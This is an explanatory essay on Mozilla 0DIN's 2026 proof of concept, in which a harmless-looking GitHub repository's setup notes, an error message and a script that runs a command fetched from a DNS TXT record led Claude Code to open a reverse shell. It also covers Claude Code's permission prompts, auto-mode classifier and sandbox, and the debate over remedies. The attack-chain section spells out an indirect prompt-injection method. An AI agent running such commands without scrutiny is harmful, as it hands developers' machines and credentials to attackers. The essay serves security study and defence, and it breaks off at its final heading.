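# Mozilla 0DIN's demonstration that a clean-looking GitHub repository can compromise a developer using Claude Code

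## Coding agents, repositories and prompt injection

On 25 June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, showed that the coding agent Claude Code could give an attacker control of a developer's computer after the developer asked it only to get a newly downloaded project running. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) kept the harmful command out of the project itself and had a setup script fetch it from elsewhere at the last moment. The attack could have been stopped at several points, so people disagree about whether the agent should show more, the developer should judge better, an automatic check should step in, or the whole process should run somewhere it can do little harm.

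A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on a computer to finish a programming task. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A *repository* is a project's folder of code and documents, which developers usually share through a site such as GitHub.

### How an agent sets up an unfamiliar project

Most software needs some setup before it will run, so a typical repository includes instructions for installing packages, filling in a configuration file and running a one-time setup command. Developers used to follow these instructions by hand, and part of the appeal of a coding agent is that it does this for them.

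Claude Code consists of a language model and a program around it. The model produces text, including requests to open a file or run a command. The program carries out those requests and returns the results to the model as more text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, which repeats until the task is complete and can run to dozens of actions in a row.

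In a setup task, the agent typically starts by reading the setup notes and any other files that look relevant. It then installs the packages listed in the notes, which are other people's code, usually from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). When it tries to start the program, something often fails, perhaps because of a missing setting or a wrong version. The agent reads the error message, works out a likely fix, applies it and tries again. Many error messages include the fix, and an agent needs to act on them to be useful.

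When a coding agent sets up a repository, much of the text it relies on comes from a stranger. This includes the setup notes and the error messages that the code prints when it fails. Some repositories also contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, which Claude Code takes into account in every session. The agent may see only part of what runs, since one short command can start a script, and that script can start another or download something else.

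### What lies within the agent's reach

All of this happens with the developer's own access rights. Anthropic writes that Claude Code can run any command the developer could run from the command line. Both use the same user account, so the operating system does not distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent issued.

That account can usually reach much more than the project. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts and services. Programmers keep many of them in files on their machines or in environment variables, which are named values that programs started from the same session can read. Hall and Engelbrecht write that their attacker could have taken several, including keys for Anthropic's and Amazon's services and a GitHub token.

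Real attackers look for much the same things. In September 2025 a self-replicating worm infected more than 500 npm packages. It searched the machines it reached for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also lists npm tokens and SSH keys among the credentials attackers stole through poisoned packages in 2026. An npm token can let its holder publish new versions of the developer's packages, and an SSH key can give access to other computers.

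The number of secrets on a single machine is harder to estimate. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, gives figures from a later wave of the same worm. Across 6,943 compromised machines, the company found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about 42 appearances and fewer than five distinct secrets per machine. The average for a developer's own laptop could be quite different, because 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically. Even a single live token may be enough for an attacker if it opens the employer's cloud account.

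### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model has no dependable way to take instructions only from the developer and treat everything else as information. Before each step, the model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) containing the developer's request, the maker's standing instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The model uses that sequence to predict what text should come next. Training makes it likely to comply with the user's requests, but a sentence in a file consists of the same kind of tokens as a sentence from the user, and the model processes both in the same way.

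Developers of these systems use labels and separators to mark which part is which. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The labels are themselves text in the same sequence, and the model may not give them the right weight.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older software fault that let attackers type database commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database engine can never interpret them as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for language models. A database separates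 instructions from data, whereas a model only predicts the next token, so defences have to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C thinks it very possible that the problem will never be fully fixed.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for that pessimism. Current models put instructions and data through the same *embedding*, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers. The paper proves that perfect prevention is impossible in such a design unless something enforces a separation. The theorem does not predict how often attacks will succeed against a well-trained model, and it leaves room for restrictions outside the model that limit what a successful attack can do.

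*Prompt injection*, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or the company that deployed it. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, for example a customer who talks a company's chatbot into revealing its confidential instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read while it works for somebody else, such as a file, a web page or an error message.

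The second term comes from *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023). They wrote that researchers had previously assumed the person prompting the model was also the attacker. They pointed out that when an application fetches documents for its model, outsiders can use those documents to reach the model without direct access to the application. Their attacks worked against Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, and against code-completion engines. They compared processing a fetched prompt to running arbitrary code, which was mostly an analogy in 2023 but is close to a literal description for a coding agent, because the agent has a command line.

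David C gives a harmless example in which a recruiter asks a model to judge whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has added a hidden line instructing the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also reads the hidden line and may act on it, even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

People can dispute whether 0DIN's demonstration was prompt injection in the strict sense, although Hall and Engelbrecht use the term. Setup notes consist of instructions, and the developer has asked the agent to follow them. A hidden instruction in a CV is easier to classify because it is clearly out of place.

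Prompt injection exploits what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights can steer into using those rights on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. On an ordinary laptop, a coding agent's tools include the developer's command line.

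### The settings around the agent

Nobody can guarantee that a model will never follow injected instructions, so the makers of coding agents add controls outside the model. Four of Claude Code's controls are relevant to 0DIN's demonstration.

When a developer opens an interactive session in a folder they have not trusted before, Claude Code shows a *trust dialog* before any work starts, asking whether they trust the folder's contents. If they say yes, their approval normally applies to later sessions in that folder too.

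While working in Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code shows the developer a *permission prompt* before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer can approve the action once or allow it from then on.

*Auto mode* replaces most of those questions. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it flags as unsafe, for instance because they go beyond what the developer asked for.

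The *sandbox* limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach once they are running. The operating system enforces these limits, but Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could, as Anthropic explains, send out the developer's SSH keys, and an agent with unrestricted disk access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

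When Hall and Engelbrecht published in June 2026, Claude Code asked the developer for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the post that introduced auto mode on 24 March, describes a default in which every file edit and shell command needs approval. Auto mode was then a preview that developers had to choose for themselves. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as it had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). More recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

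In June 2026, Claude Code shipped with permission prompts on by default, but for a large share of users that default applied only partly. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had by then written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. About 62% had at some point either switched the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

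### DNS TXT records and reverse shells

0DIN's demonstration also relied on two things unrelated to AI. The first is a feature of the Domain Name System (DNS), which mostly translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A domain's owner can also publish other entries there, including *DNS TXT records*, which hold short pieces of text that any computer can look up. Organisations use these records for routine administrative tasks, such as proving to an e-mail provider that they own a domain, and a lookup on its own is unremarkable.

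The text has no effect until a program fetches it and uses it. Hall and Engelbrecht put their *payload*, the part of an attack that does the harm once it runs, in a record of this kind. A domain's owner can rewrite the record at any time without changing the repository that leads to it.

A *shell* is a program through which a person types commands to a computer. In a *reverse shell*, the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker, who then types commands over it, whereas in ordinary remote access an administrator connects to the machine from outside and logs in. Attackers like reverse shells because firewalls tend to restrict incoming connections much more than outgoing ones. The attacker needs no password, and the commands run with the rights of the account that opened the connection, which is normally the developer's if a coding agent's command opened it.

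## What 0DIN demonstrated and what it left out

Hall and Engelbrecht published their demonstration on the website of 0DIN, an organisation that pays people to find flaws in AI systems and sells protection against them. The name is short for 0Day Investigative Network, after "zero-day", a flaw that a product's maker does not yet know about. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched the programme in June 2024, according to CyberMaterial's *Mozilla Launches 0Din Bug Bounty* (2024).

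A bug bounty programme rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Mozilla's launch announcement, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, traces the practice to Netscape in the mid-1990s. Some AI companies already offered bounties in 2024, but Mozilla objected that these either covered only the software around the models or ran for a limited time. It wanted a permanent programme for flaws in the models themselves.

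0DIN now also accepts reports about applications built on models. Under terms last updated on 2 October 2026, a report can earn between $500 and $15,000. To qualify, a flaw must start with a prompt injection and lead to an unauthorised action. 0DIN rates running commands as more severe than reading or changing data, so an outsider who reported an attack like Hall and Engelbrecht's would be seeking the highest severity rating.

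0DIN also sells products based on the reports, and on its home page it describes the flow of fresh attacks as "the engine behind everything we sell". In July 2025 0DIN's head, Figueroa, announced a feed of newly found attacks and a scanner that turns validated bounty reports into tests of a customer's own models (*ODIN Product Launch*, 2025). 0DIN has since added detection software that other companies can build into their products.

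The post about Claude Code promotes these products with an advert for the scanner's datasheet partway through the account of the attack and an offer of a product demonstration at the end. 0DIN's *Product Updates* lists a free security assessment on 21 July 2026 and a detector for prompt attacks on 5 August, both within six weeks of the post. But Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a free, open-source version of the scanner, with tests drawn from the bounty programme.

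This commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that the attack worked, because the post contains enough technical detail for other researchers to repeat it. The interest does make it more important that Hall and Engelbrecht describe one vivid success and give no figures.

### From setup notes to reverse shell

The demonstration is a *proof of concept*, a working attack that researchers build to show what is possible, without using it on victims. Hall and Engelbrecht asked whether an attacker who controls only a public GitHub repository could run code on the machine of a developer using Claude Code. Strictly speaking, the attacker also needs a domain and a server to receive the connection, but neither is hard to get.

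The attack ran as follows:

1. The repository contained ordinary-looking notes for a first-time setup. They told the reader to install the required packages and then run an initialisation command once. The developer asked Claude Code to get the project running.
2. Claude Code read the notes and installed the packages.
3. It then tried to use the software. A Python package in the project refused to work until someone had initialised it, and stopped with an error message that named the command to run.
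4. Claude Code ran that command, treating the error as a routine setup problem.
5. The command started a setup script, which looked up a DNS TXT record and ran the text it found there as a command.
6. That text opened a reverse shell to the attacker's server.

All the developer saw in the terminal was a line reporting that initialisation had begun and another reporting that the environment was ready.

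Most of these parts also appear in legitimate projects. Many packages refuse to run before setup, and many setup scripts fetch a configuration value from somewhere else. This script was unusual because it executed the value it fetched. A configuration value is normally a setting that the program stores or reads, such as an address or a version number.

The agent already had an instruction in the setup notes to run the initialisation command before anything else, and the error message repeated it. Hall and Engelbrecht do not explain why Claude Code tried the software first, or establish whether the notes or the error message did more to prompt the command.

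### "Three indirection steps away"

Hall and Engelbrecht write that the reverse shell was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated". In programming, indirection means reaching something through a pointer to it. They count the error message, the script that fetched a value, and the DNS record that held it as the three steps. The model chose a short command to fix an error, and that command contained no reference to a remote connection.

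The count is a little imprecise, because Claude Code did read the error message and act on it. The other two steps were hidden from the agent to different degrees. The setup script was a file on the developer's disk, so Claude Code could have opened it before running the command. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report whether it did. The command that opened the shell was only in the DNS record, which was outside the repository.

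This difference limits one of 0DIN's larger claims, that no scanner would ever catch the payload, no human reviewer would ever see it and the agent would never have a chance to look at it before running it. For anyone who examines only the repository, that is true of the text in the record. But any reader of the script could find the line that fetches and runs that text, so people can reasonably argue about whether the repository was "clean".

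Hall and Engelbrecht argue that ordinary defences would miss the attack because its parts sit in places that nobody examines together. A tool that checks code without running it finds a DNS lookup in a script. A network monitor finds a computer looking up a name, which computers do constantly. The agent sees a setup step that the developer wanted done. The reasoning is plausible, but they do not name any scanner or monitoring product that they tried, so it remains an argument about what such tools would do.

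The last step is also easier to spot than the others. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware*, which SoylentNews reposted in full in mid-July, notes that opening the remote shell looks odd and that a company with tightly controlled network access could catch it. It adds that most developers do not work on such a network.

### What the attacker would gain

According to Hall and Engelbrecht, the attacker gets an interactive shell with the developer's access rights. The attacker can read each result before choosing the next command, so they do not need to decide in advance what to look for.

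The attacker's most immediate gain is the credentials in the session's environment variables. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) adds source code and browser sessions. Hall and Engelbrecht mention neither, but the addition is fair because both usually belong to the same user account.

The attacker could also gain lasting access. A reverse shell works only while the connection is open, but Hall and Engelbrecht point out that an attacker could use that time to set up a way back in, such as a new login key, a recurring task or a backdoor. Closing Claude Code and deleting the project would not then remove the attacker's access.

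Storing the payload in a DNS record also lets the attacker change it without leaving a trace in the repository's history. A tool that compares versions of the project therefore cannot detect the change, and a developer who has checked every file still does not know what the script will fetch when it runs.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that a single link in a job advert, a tutorial or a Slack message "hits everyone who opens it with Claude Code". This goes further than their evidence, because nothing in the published attack chain runs when a developer merely opens the repository. The developer has to ask Claude Code to set up the project, Claude Code has to run the initialisation command, and the permission settings have to allow it. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats the claim, attributing it to Mozilla, without mentioning these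 conditions.

### What the post does not report

Hall and Engelbrecht do not name the model or the version of Claude Code they used. Anthropic updates both, and a newer model might be less likely to run the setup script, or just as likely. 0DIN recommends that outside researchers list the affected models when they first describe a finding, and it pays only for flaws that affect the latest generation of models. Those rules do not cover 0DIN's own posts, but they show that 0DIN considers this information basic.

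Hall and Engelbrecht also don't state the permission setting, which is the most important omission for judging Claude Code's safeguards. Permission prompts were on by default in June 2026, but they write that there was "no suspicious command anyone had to approve". That could mean that nobody had to approve anything, or that somebody approved commands that did not look suspicious. Elsewhere they call the setup step "pre-authorised" and write that everything after the developer's request happened autonomously. That sounds as if the user had already allowed such commands or switched the prompts off, though it would also fit auto mode.

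Each of these possibilities would make the demonstration evidence of something different:

- With prompts on, a person looked at the initialisation command and let it run.
- In auto mode, the classifier failed to block it.
- With prompts off, neither safeguard had a chance to act, and the result says nothing about how well either works.

Many developers had loosened the default by June, so none of these set-ups would have been unrealistic.

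It is also unclear whether the trust dialog would have appeared. In one passage the developer has already downloaded the project when Claude Code starts work, and in another the developer copies the link and asks Claude Code to get the project running. The dialog would normally appear if the developer started a new session in the downloaded folder, but might not if the agent downloaded the project during a session in a folder the developer already trusted. Hall and Engelbrecht mention neither the dialog nor the sandbox.

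Hall and Engelbrecht also do not say how many times they tried the attack. Researchers usually summarise this kind of test with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attack achieved its goal. One success proves that the attack can work but is very little evidence of how often it will. Their account is consistent with a single successful attempt, in which case a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. It is also consistent with forty attempts of which they wrote up the only one that worked, an observed rate of 2.5%.

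0DIN is well equipped to measure this. It advertises a scanner that tracks attack success rates over time and repeats the same tests whenever a customer changes models. A sample alert on its home page shows one attack's success rate rising from 31% to 48%.

Hall and Engelbrecht write about coding agents in general but report results only for Claude Code. Other agents may well be exposed, since they also read notes, recover from errors and run commands. eWeek draws that conclusion about any agent that reads untrusted project files and has a developer's permissions. The inference is reasonable, but the demonstration did not test it.

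Finally, the post does not mention a report to Anthropic. Someone may have told the company, but readers cannot tell whether it had a chance to reproduce the attack, dispute it or change anything before 25 June. When an outside researcher sells 0DIN a flaw in an application, 0DIN promises to contact the maker and allow up to 120 days for a fix before publishing. If three attempts over two weeks get no answer, it publishes within 30 days. These terms, as they stood in October, cover purchased reports, so they do not show that Hall and Engelbrecht broke a rule.

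Later publications have not filled these gaps. The post has no update, and 0DIN's product announcements from July and August do not follow up on it. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. The SecurityWeek and eWeek articles include no comment from the company, and neither outlet mentions asking for one.

### Errors in the coverage

Tom's Hardware covered the demonstration on 28 June, and many other outlets followed over the next week. Some described it accurately. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) called it a proof of concept and briefly set out the attack chain correctly, as did eWeek and, in Russian, Xakep's *Даже «чистый» репозиторий на GitHub может представлять опасность для ИИ-агентов* (2026). Xakep noted that the attack was so far only a proof of concept and, like Hall and Engelbrecht, presented fake job adverts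 and tutorials as ways attackers could spread such a repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht described one repository, made for a demonstration. They did not report a search of GitHub, a count of malicious projects or any victims. The worst error appeared on the technology site HotHardware, where Harper's *Mozilla Warns GitHub Repos Can Trick AI Tools Into Hacking Your PC* wrongly said that 0DIN had "discovered widespread prompt injection AI malware plaguing the GitHub ecosystem". Harper also thought that outdated models would probably be even more vulnerable. That may be true, but Hall and Engelbrecht did not compare models, so their post offers no evidence for it.

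The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* classes the demonstration as an incident, on the grounds that it caused "direct harm to developers through potential unauthorized access". The phrase contradicts itself, because potential access has not yet harmed anyone. The entry marks this text as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone counting the monitor's entries to estimate how often coding agents cause harm would still include this one.

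Other outlets misstated where the harmful part of the attack was. SecurityWeek's summary line refers to prompts hidden in a repository, but its article correctly reports that the repository held no malicious instructions. The setup notes and the error message were in plain view, unlike a hidden line in a CV. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, makes the same mistake, although the article explains that the malicious code was never in the repository.

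The DNS record held only the final command, although a summary line accompanying TechRadar's article *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the researchers hid "an entire cyberattack" inside it. Without the notes, the package and the script in the repository, Claude Code would have had no reason to run anything that looked up the record.

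Tom's Hardware went beyond the evidence in saying that almost every agent is susceptible to this type of attack. It also mistook the package in the demonstration for a commonly used monitoring tool with a fake startup script added. In Hall and Engelbrecht's account, the project is a deployment platform, software for putting other software into service, and the package that refuses to start is part of it. The mistake makes it sound as if the attacker had corrupted a well-known product, when the developer in the demonstration was setting up a stranger's project.

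eWeek's article also cites a separate study in which prompt injections made GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two other coding tools, execute malicious commands in up to 84% of cases. That study used its own 314 payloads, and the 84% figure is not an estimate of how often 0DIN's repository would succeed against Claude Code, though readers could take it that way.

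## The view that agents should show what a command will run

As a remedy, Hall and Engelbrecht propose that before a coding agent runs a setup command, it should show the developer the command, the contents of any script the command calls, and anything that script fetches while it runs.

Each part of the attack looked ordinary on its own, so someone has to examine the whole chain, and the agent is probably best placed to do it. Scanning a repository doesn't reveal whether anyone will run the setup script, and monitoring the network doesn't reveal what a script will do with the result of a lookup. The agent has the setup notes and the error message, can open every file in the project, and issues the command itself. Opening one more file before issuing the command would take little extra work.

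A developer working by hand might not have done better, since plenty of people would have copied the initialisation command from the notes without opening the script behind it. 0DIN is therefore holding agents to a higher standard than many developers meet, but that seems fair when reading a file takes an agent so little effort. A change to the agent would also reach its users with the next update, whereas advice works only if each developer decides to follow it.

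### What the developer would have seen

If Claude Code had shown only the command, the developer would have seen one short line telling Python to initialise the project's own package, as the setup notes instructed, and would have had little reason to refuse it.

If Claude Code had also shown the scripts, the developer would have seen the shell script that the package calls. The published version has only four working lines, one of which runs whatever text the DNS lookup returns. Someone who knows shell scripting could spot the problem in seconds, but a less experienced developer might see a lookup labelled as configuration and continue.

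Showing the fetched text would have put the payload on the screen, but the record held it in encoded form, so the agent would also have had to decode it. An experienced developer would then have recognised a command that opens a connection to an unknown server.

Press summaries differ on how much 0DIN wants agents to show. The Decoder reported only that agents should show what is in a setup script before running it. Help Net Security reported more broadly that agents should show what a command will execute at runtime. Showing the contents of a setup script is much easier to build.

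### How much of a script an agent can usefully show

The command and the scripts exist before anything runs, so the agent only has to read them, which would have been quick in the demonstration.

In an ordinary project, an initialisation command may start Python, which loads the project's package, which in turn loads other packages that the agent installed a minute earlier. The command will run all of that code, which could easily come to tens of thousands of lines in a medium-sized project, and no developer will read that much in a permission prompt. Which files run can also depend on the operating system or on a setting, and computer scientists have proved that no procedure can predict the behaviour of every program.

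The agent would therefore have to select which lines to show, such as those that start other programs, contact the network or run text as code. But if the language model selects them, the developer is relying on a model that has just read the attacker's files. A summary from that model is weaker evidence than the lines themselves, so Hall and Engelbrecht are right to ask for the contents. A conventional program could search for such lines without being open to prompt injection, though it would miss some and flag many harmless ones.

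### Text that can change after the agent shows it

The fetched text is harder to show because it isn't on the developer's machine until the script retrieves it. The agent could look up the DNS record in advance and display the result, but the script would then do its own lookup and might get a different result. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used.

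Hall and Engelbrecht list the ability to swap the payload as one of the attacker's advantages, but they don't discuss how it undermines their own recommendation. A developer who read and approved a harmless answer could end up worse off than one who saw no answer, because the display would have given false reassurance.

An agent could avoid this problem by saving the text it displayed and allowing only that text to run. Anthropic has built something similar for plugins, Claude Code's add-ons. To download some plugins, Claude Code has to run a command supplied by the plugin's catalogue. Since 20 August 2026, it has shown that command before running it. Since 14 September, an automated installer has been able to approve the command by supplying a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact text that Claude Code displayed. If the text changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and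 the approval doesn't apply.

This works for plugins because Claude Code itself obtains the command and runs it, whereas a project's setup script fetches the command itself. To get the same guarantee, Claude Code would have to intercept the script's network traffic and return the stored answer, which is much harder than adding text to a permission prompt. Without that, an agent can accurately tell the developer only that the script will fetch text from a particular address and run it, and that the text could be anything.

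### Treating the warning as a reason to stop

0DIN could reply that this warning is enough. A developer doesn't need to know what a DNS record contains to decide that a stranger's setup script shouldn't run it as a command. The agent could refuse such steps by default and let the developer override this after reading the script. The decision wouldn't depend on the payload's contents, so it wouldn't matter that they can change. I think this is the best form of the proposal, though it is stricter than what Hall and Engelbrecht wrote.

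Claude Code's auto mode already has a similar rule. Anthropic lists downloading and executing code among the actions that the mode's classifier blocks by default. A version of the rules that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog also covered running code from an outside repository downloaded earlier in the session. That would fit 0DIN's demonstration fairly well if Claude Code downloaded the project, but not if the developer downloaded it before the session began.

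The classifier may not see the script it needs to apply the rule. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, instead of leaving the review to Anthropic's servers, it omits the files Claude has read and the results of earlier commands. Anthropic does this so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier evaluates an initialisation command without the script's contents, even if Claude has just read them.

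When a command would discard any unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code already checks for such changes itself and passes the result to the classifier. It could pass on the text of a called script in the same way, but that would also let an attacker's text reach the classifier.

The other drawback is false alarms. Some well-known tools have official installers that download a script and run it, so a strict rule would also interrupt legitimate setups. Hall and Engelbrecht do not estimate how often their warning would appear in ordinary projects. The frequency matters because people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading closely.

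### 0DIN's advice to developers

Hall and Engelbrecht also tell developers to treat setup instructions and scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends. The last part is the most useful, because an agent's suggestion to run a command is poor evidence that the command is safe when it is based on notes and error messages the attacker wrote.

The advice is sound, but developers ask an agent to get a project running so that they don't have to work through the notes and errors themselves. Reading every script first would use up much of the time the agent saves, and some users can't read shell scripts well enough for it to help.

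Claude Code also discourages developers from reading commands closely. Anthropic promoted auto mode as a replacement for approving each action, and the mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Since 26 August, permission prompts for shell commands have included a tip about auto mode and an option to approve the command and switch modes in one keystroke. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. But a developer who accepts the defaults will rarely see a setup command before it runs, let alone the script it runs.

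Hall and Engelbrecht don't specify whether "treat as untrusted" means reading the code before running it or running it somewhere it can do little damage. For untrusted content, Anthropic recommends both reviewing suggested commands before approving them and running scripts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the real one. A virtual machine fits better with handing the work to an agent, since the developer can set it up once and doesn't have to understand every script.

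### What coding agents show now

Claude Code had not adopted 0DIN's proposal by November 2026. Anthropic's example of a permission prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command that does it, but not the contents of any script the command calls. Anthropic's release notes from 24 July to 10 November list no feature that would show those contents or what a script fetches.

Saved approvals have the same limit. If a developer chooses not to be asked again about a command, Claude Code stores a rule that matches the command's text. The rule still applies even if someone later changes the script the command runs.

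On 1 September, Anthropic removed a Claude Code keyboard shortcut that explained the command in a permission prompt. Its security page still listed explanations of complex commands as a safeguard in August, but no longer did by November. The prompt still includes a short description.

Several other changes tie approvals more closely to what the developer can see. Since 18 August, Claude Code has withheld the "don't ask again" option when it can't fully display what the approval would cover. Since 30 October, it has prevented developers from approving an action in its list of recent blocks when they can't read the whole action, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window.

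A change on 1 October is closer to 0DIN's idea. A repository can contain a link that redirects a file write elsewhere on the disk. If a command would write through such a link to a sensitive file or outside the project, Claude Code now shows the real destination and waits for a person to decide. This reveals an effect that isn't visible in the command's text, but it covers only where a file ends up.

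Anthropic has also added a limited form of disclosure for network access. Since 14 September, when a session uses both auto mode and the sandbox, Claude can list the internet hosts a command needs. The classifier reviews that list together with the command, and the sandbox blocks connections to other hosts. The list does not show what the command will download from those it can reach.

Since 17 September, Claude Code has downloaded plugins from npm without running their install scripts, which removes a hidden step instead of displaying it. The change doesn't cover packages the agent installs by following a project's setup notes. In its release notes, Anthropic does not connect any of these changes to 0DIN's post.

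Google's Gemini CLI disclosed a little more even before that post. The security company Adversa AI compared what four coding agents tell developers about the helper programs that a project can make the agents start. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), published in May, only Gemini CLI listed those programs by name. A careful reader can investigate a name, but a harmful program can have an ordinary one.

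Developers who want to see a script before it runs can already decline the command in the permission prompt and attach a comment asking Claude to display the script. A company can go further by writing a *hook*, a small program that Claude Code runs before each command and that can block it. Anthropic suggests using hooks to inspect a command's full text. A hook could also open the script and block the command if the script runs text from the internet.

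## The view that trusting a repository is the user's decision

Anthropic has not commented publicly on 0DIN's demonstration, but it has answered several similar reports about Claude Code fairly consistently. It says that a user who accepts the trust dialog has consented to what the folder contains, so harm that follows is outside Claude Code's *threat model*, the maker's statement of which attacks its product should withstand.

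Anthropic stated this view most clearly in its February 2026 reply to the security company Wiz. Wiz's *GhostApproval* quotes Anthropic as saying that users must confirm that they trust a directory before starting a session there, and that the user in Wiz's scenario had also approved the specific action. On this view, the user was responsible for the result because they had made both decisions.

Anthropic took the same position in August, when its security page had a passage headed "User responsibility" that made users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. By November Anthropic had removed the passage. Claude Code was starting in auto mode by then, so many users no longer reviewed most commands, though Anthropic did not give this as the reason.

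### The case for making trust the boundary

Running a stranger's code was dangerous long before coding agents existed. A developer who downloads a project and runs its install script by hand gives the project's author the same access that 0DIN's attacker obtained, and people don't treat that as a flaw in the terminal. Help Net Security describes the old convention as inspecting a project before running it. In Anthropic's view, an agent speeds up the setup, but the developer still decides whether to run the project.

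Developer tools also have to run project code to be useful, because testing a program means running it. Many teams deliberately put shared settings in the repository, which Anthropic recommends so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Even *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), which reports three serious flaws in how Claude Code handled such files, says the design makes sense for teams. A colleague's setup script and an attacker's can look much the same, because both install software and contact servers. Often only the developer knows where the project came from.

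A software maker also needs a security boundary it can enforce. Anthropic's engineers can test whether Claude Code runs anything from a project before the user accepts the trust dialog, and fix it if it does. They could not promise that a trusted project will never do harm, because every malicious npm package an agent installed would then count as a flaw in Claude Code.

Other toolmakers use similar boundaries. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* compares Claude Code's trust dialog to the one in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI provides its full functionality only after the user trusts a folder. Until then, it does not connect to a project's helper programs or load its custom commands.

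### Which reports Anthropic accepts

Donenfeld and Vanunu are researchers at the security company Check Point. Two of the flaws they reported have entries in CVE, a public catalogue of known security flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug that could make Claude Code run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes a flaw that could send data, including the user's Anthropic key, to an attacker before the user had confirmed trust.

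Anthropic fixed the first in 19 days and the second in two months, both times by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision. It also treated two later ways to bypass the dialog as vulnerabilities, recorded for March and April in OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026).

Anthropic has mostly rejected reports about what happens after the user has agreed to trust a repository. VentureBeat lists two from the spring of 2026 besides those from Adversa AI and Wiz. Mitiga Labs showed that a malicious package on a developer's machine could capture the tokens that Claude Code uses to reach other services, and Anthropic ruled the report out of scope within two days. OX Security reported a weakness affecting an estimated 200,000 servers that connect AI models to other software, and Anthropic called the behaviour "expected".

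These decisions suggest that Anthropic usually fixes what happens before the user accepts the dialog and leaves the rest to the user, but its response to Check Point's first report, from July 2025, was different. In that case, commands from a project's settings ran *after* the user had accepted, and Anthropic still published a security advisory, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and rewrote the warning.

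The old dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", which Donenfeld and Vanunu took to mean that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. In the advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic conceded that users may not have realised that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation.

Anthropic has, at least once, treated an unclear dialog as a vulnerability in itself. The two main disputes of 2026 were also about what Claude Code told its users, but Anthropic rejected both reports.

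### The response to TrustFall

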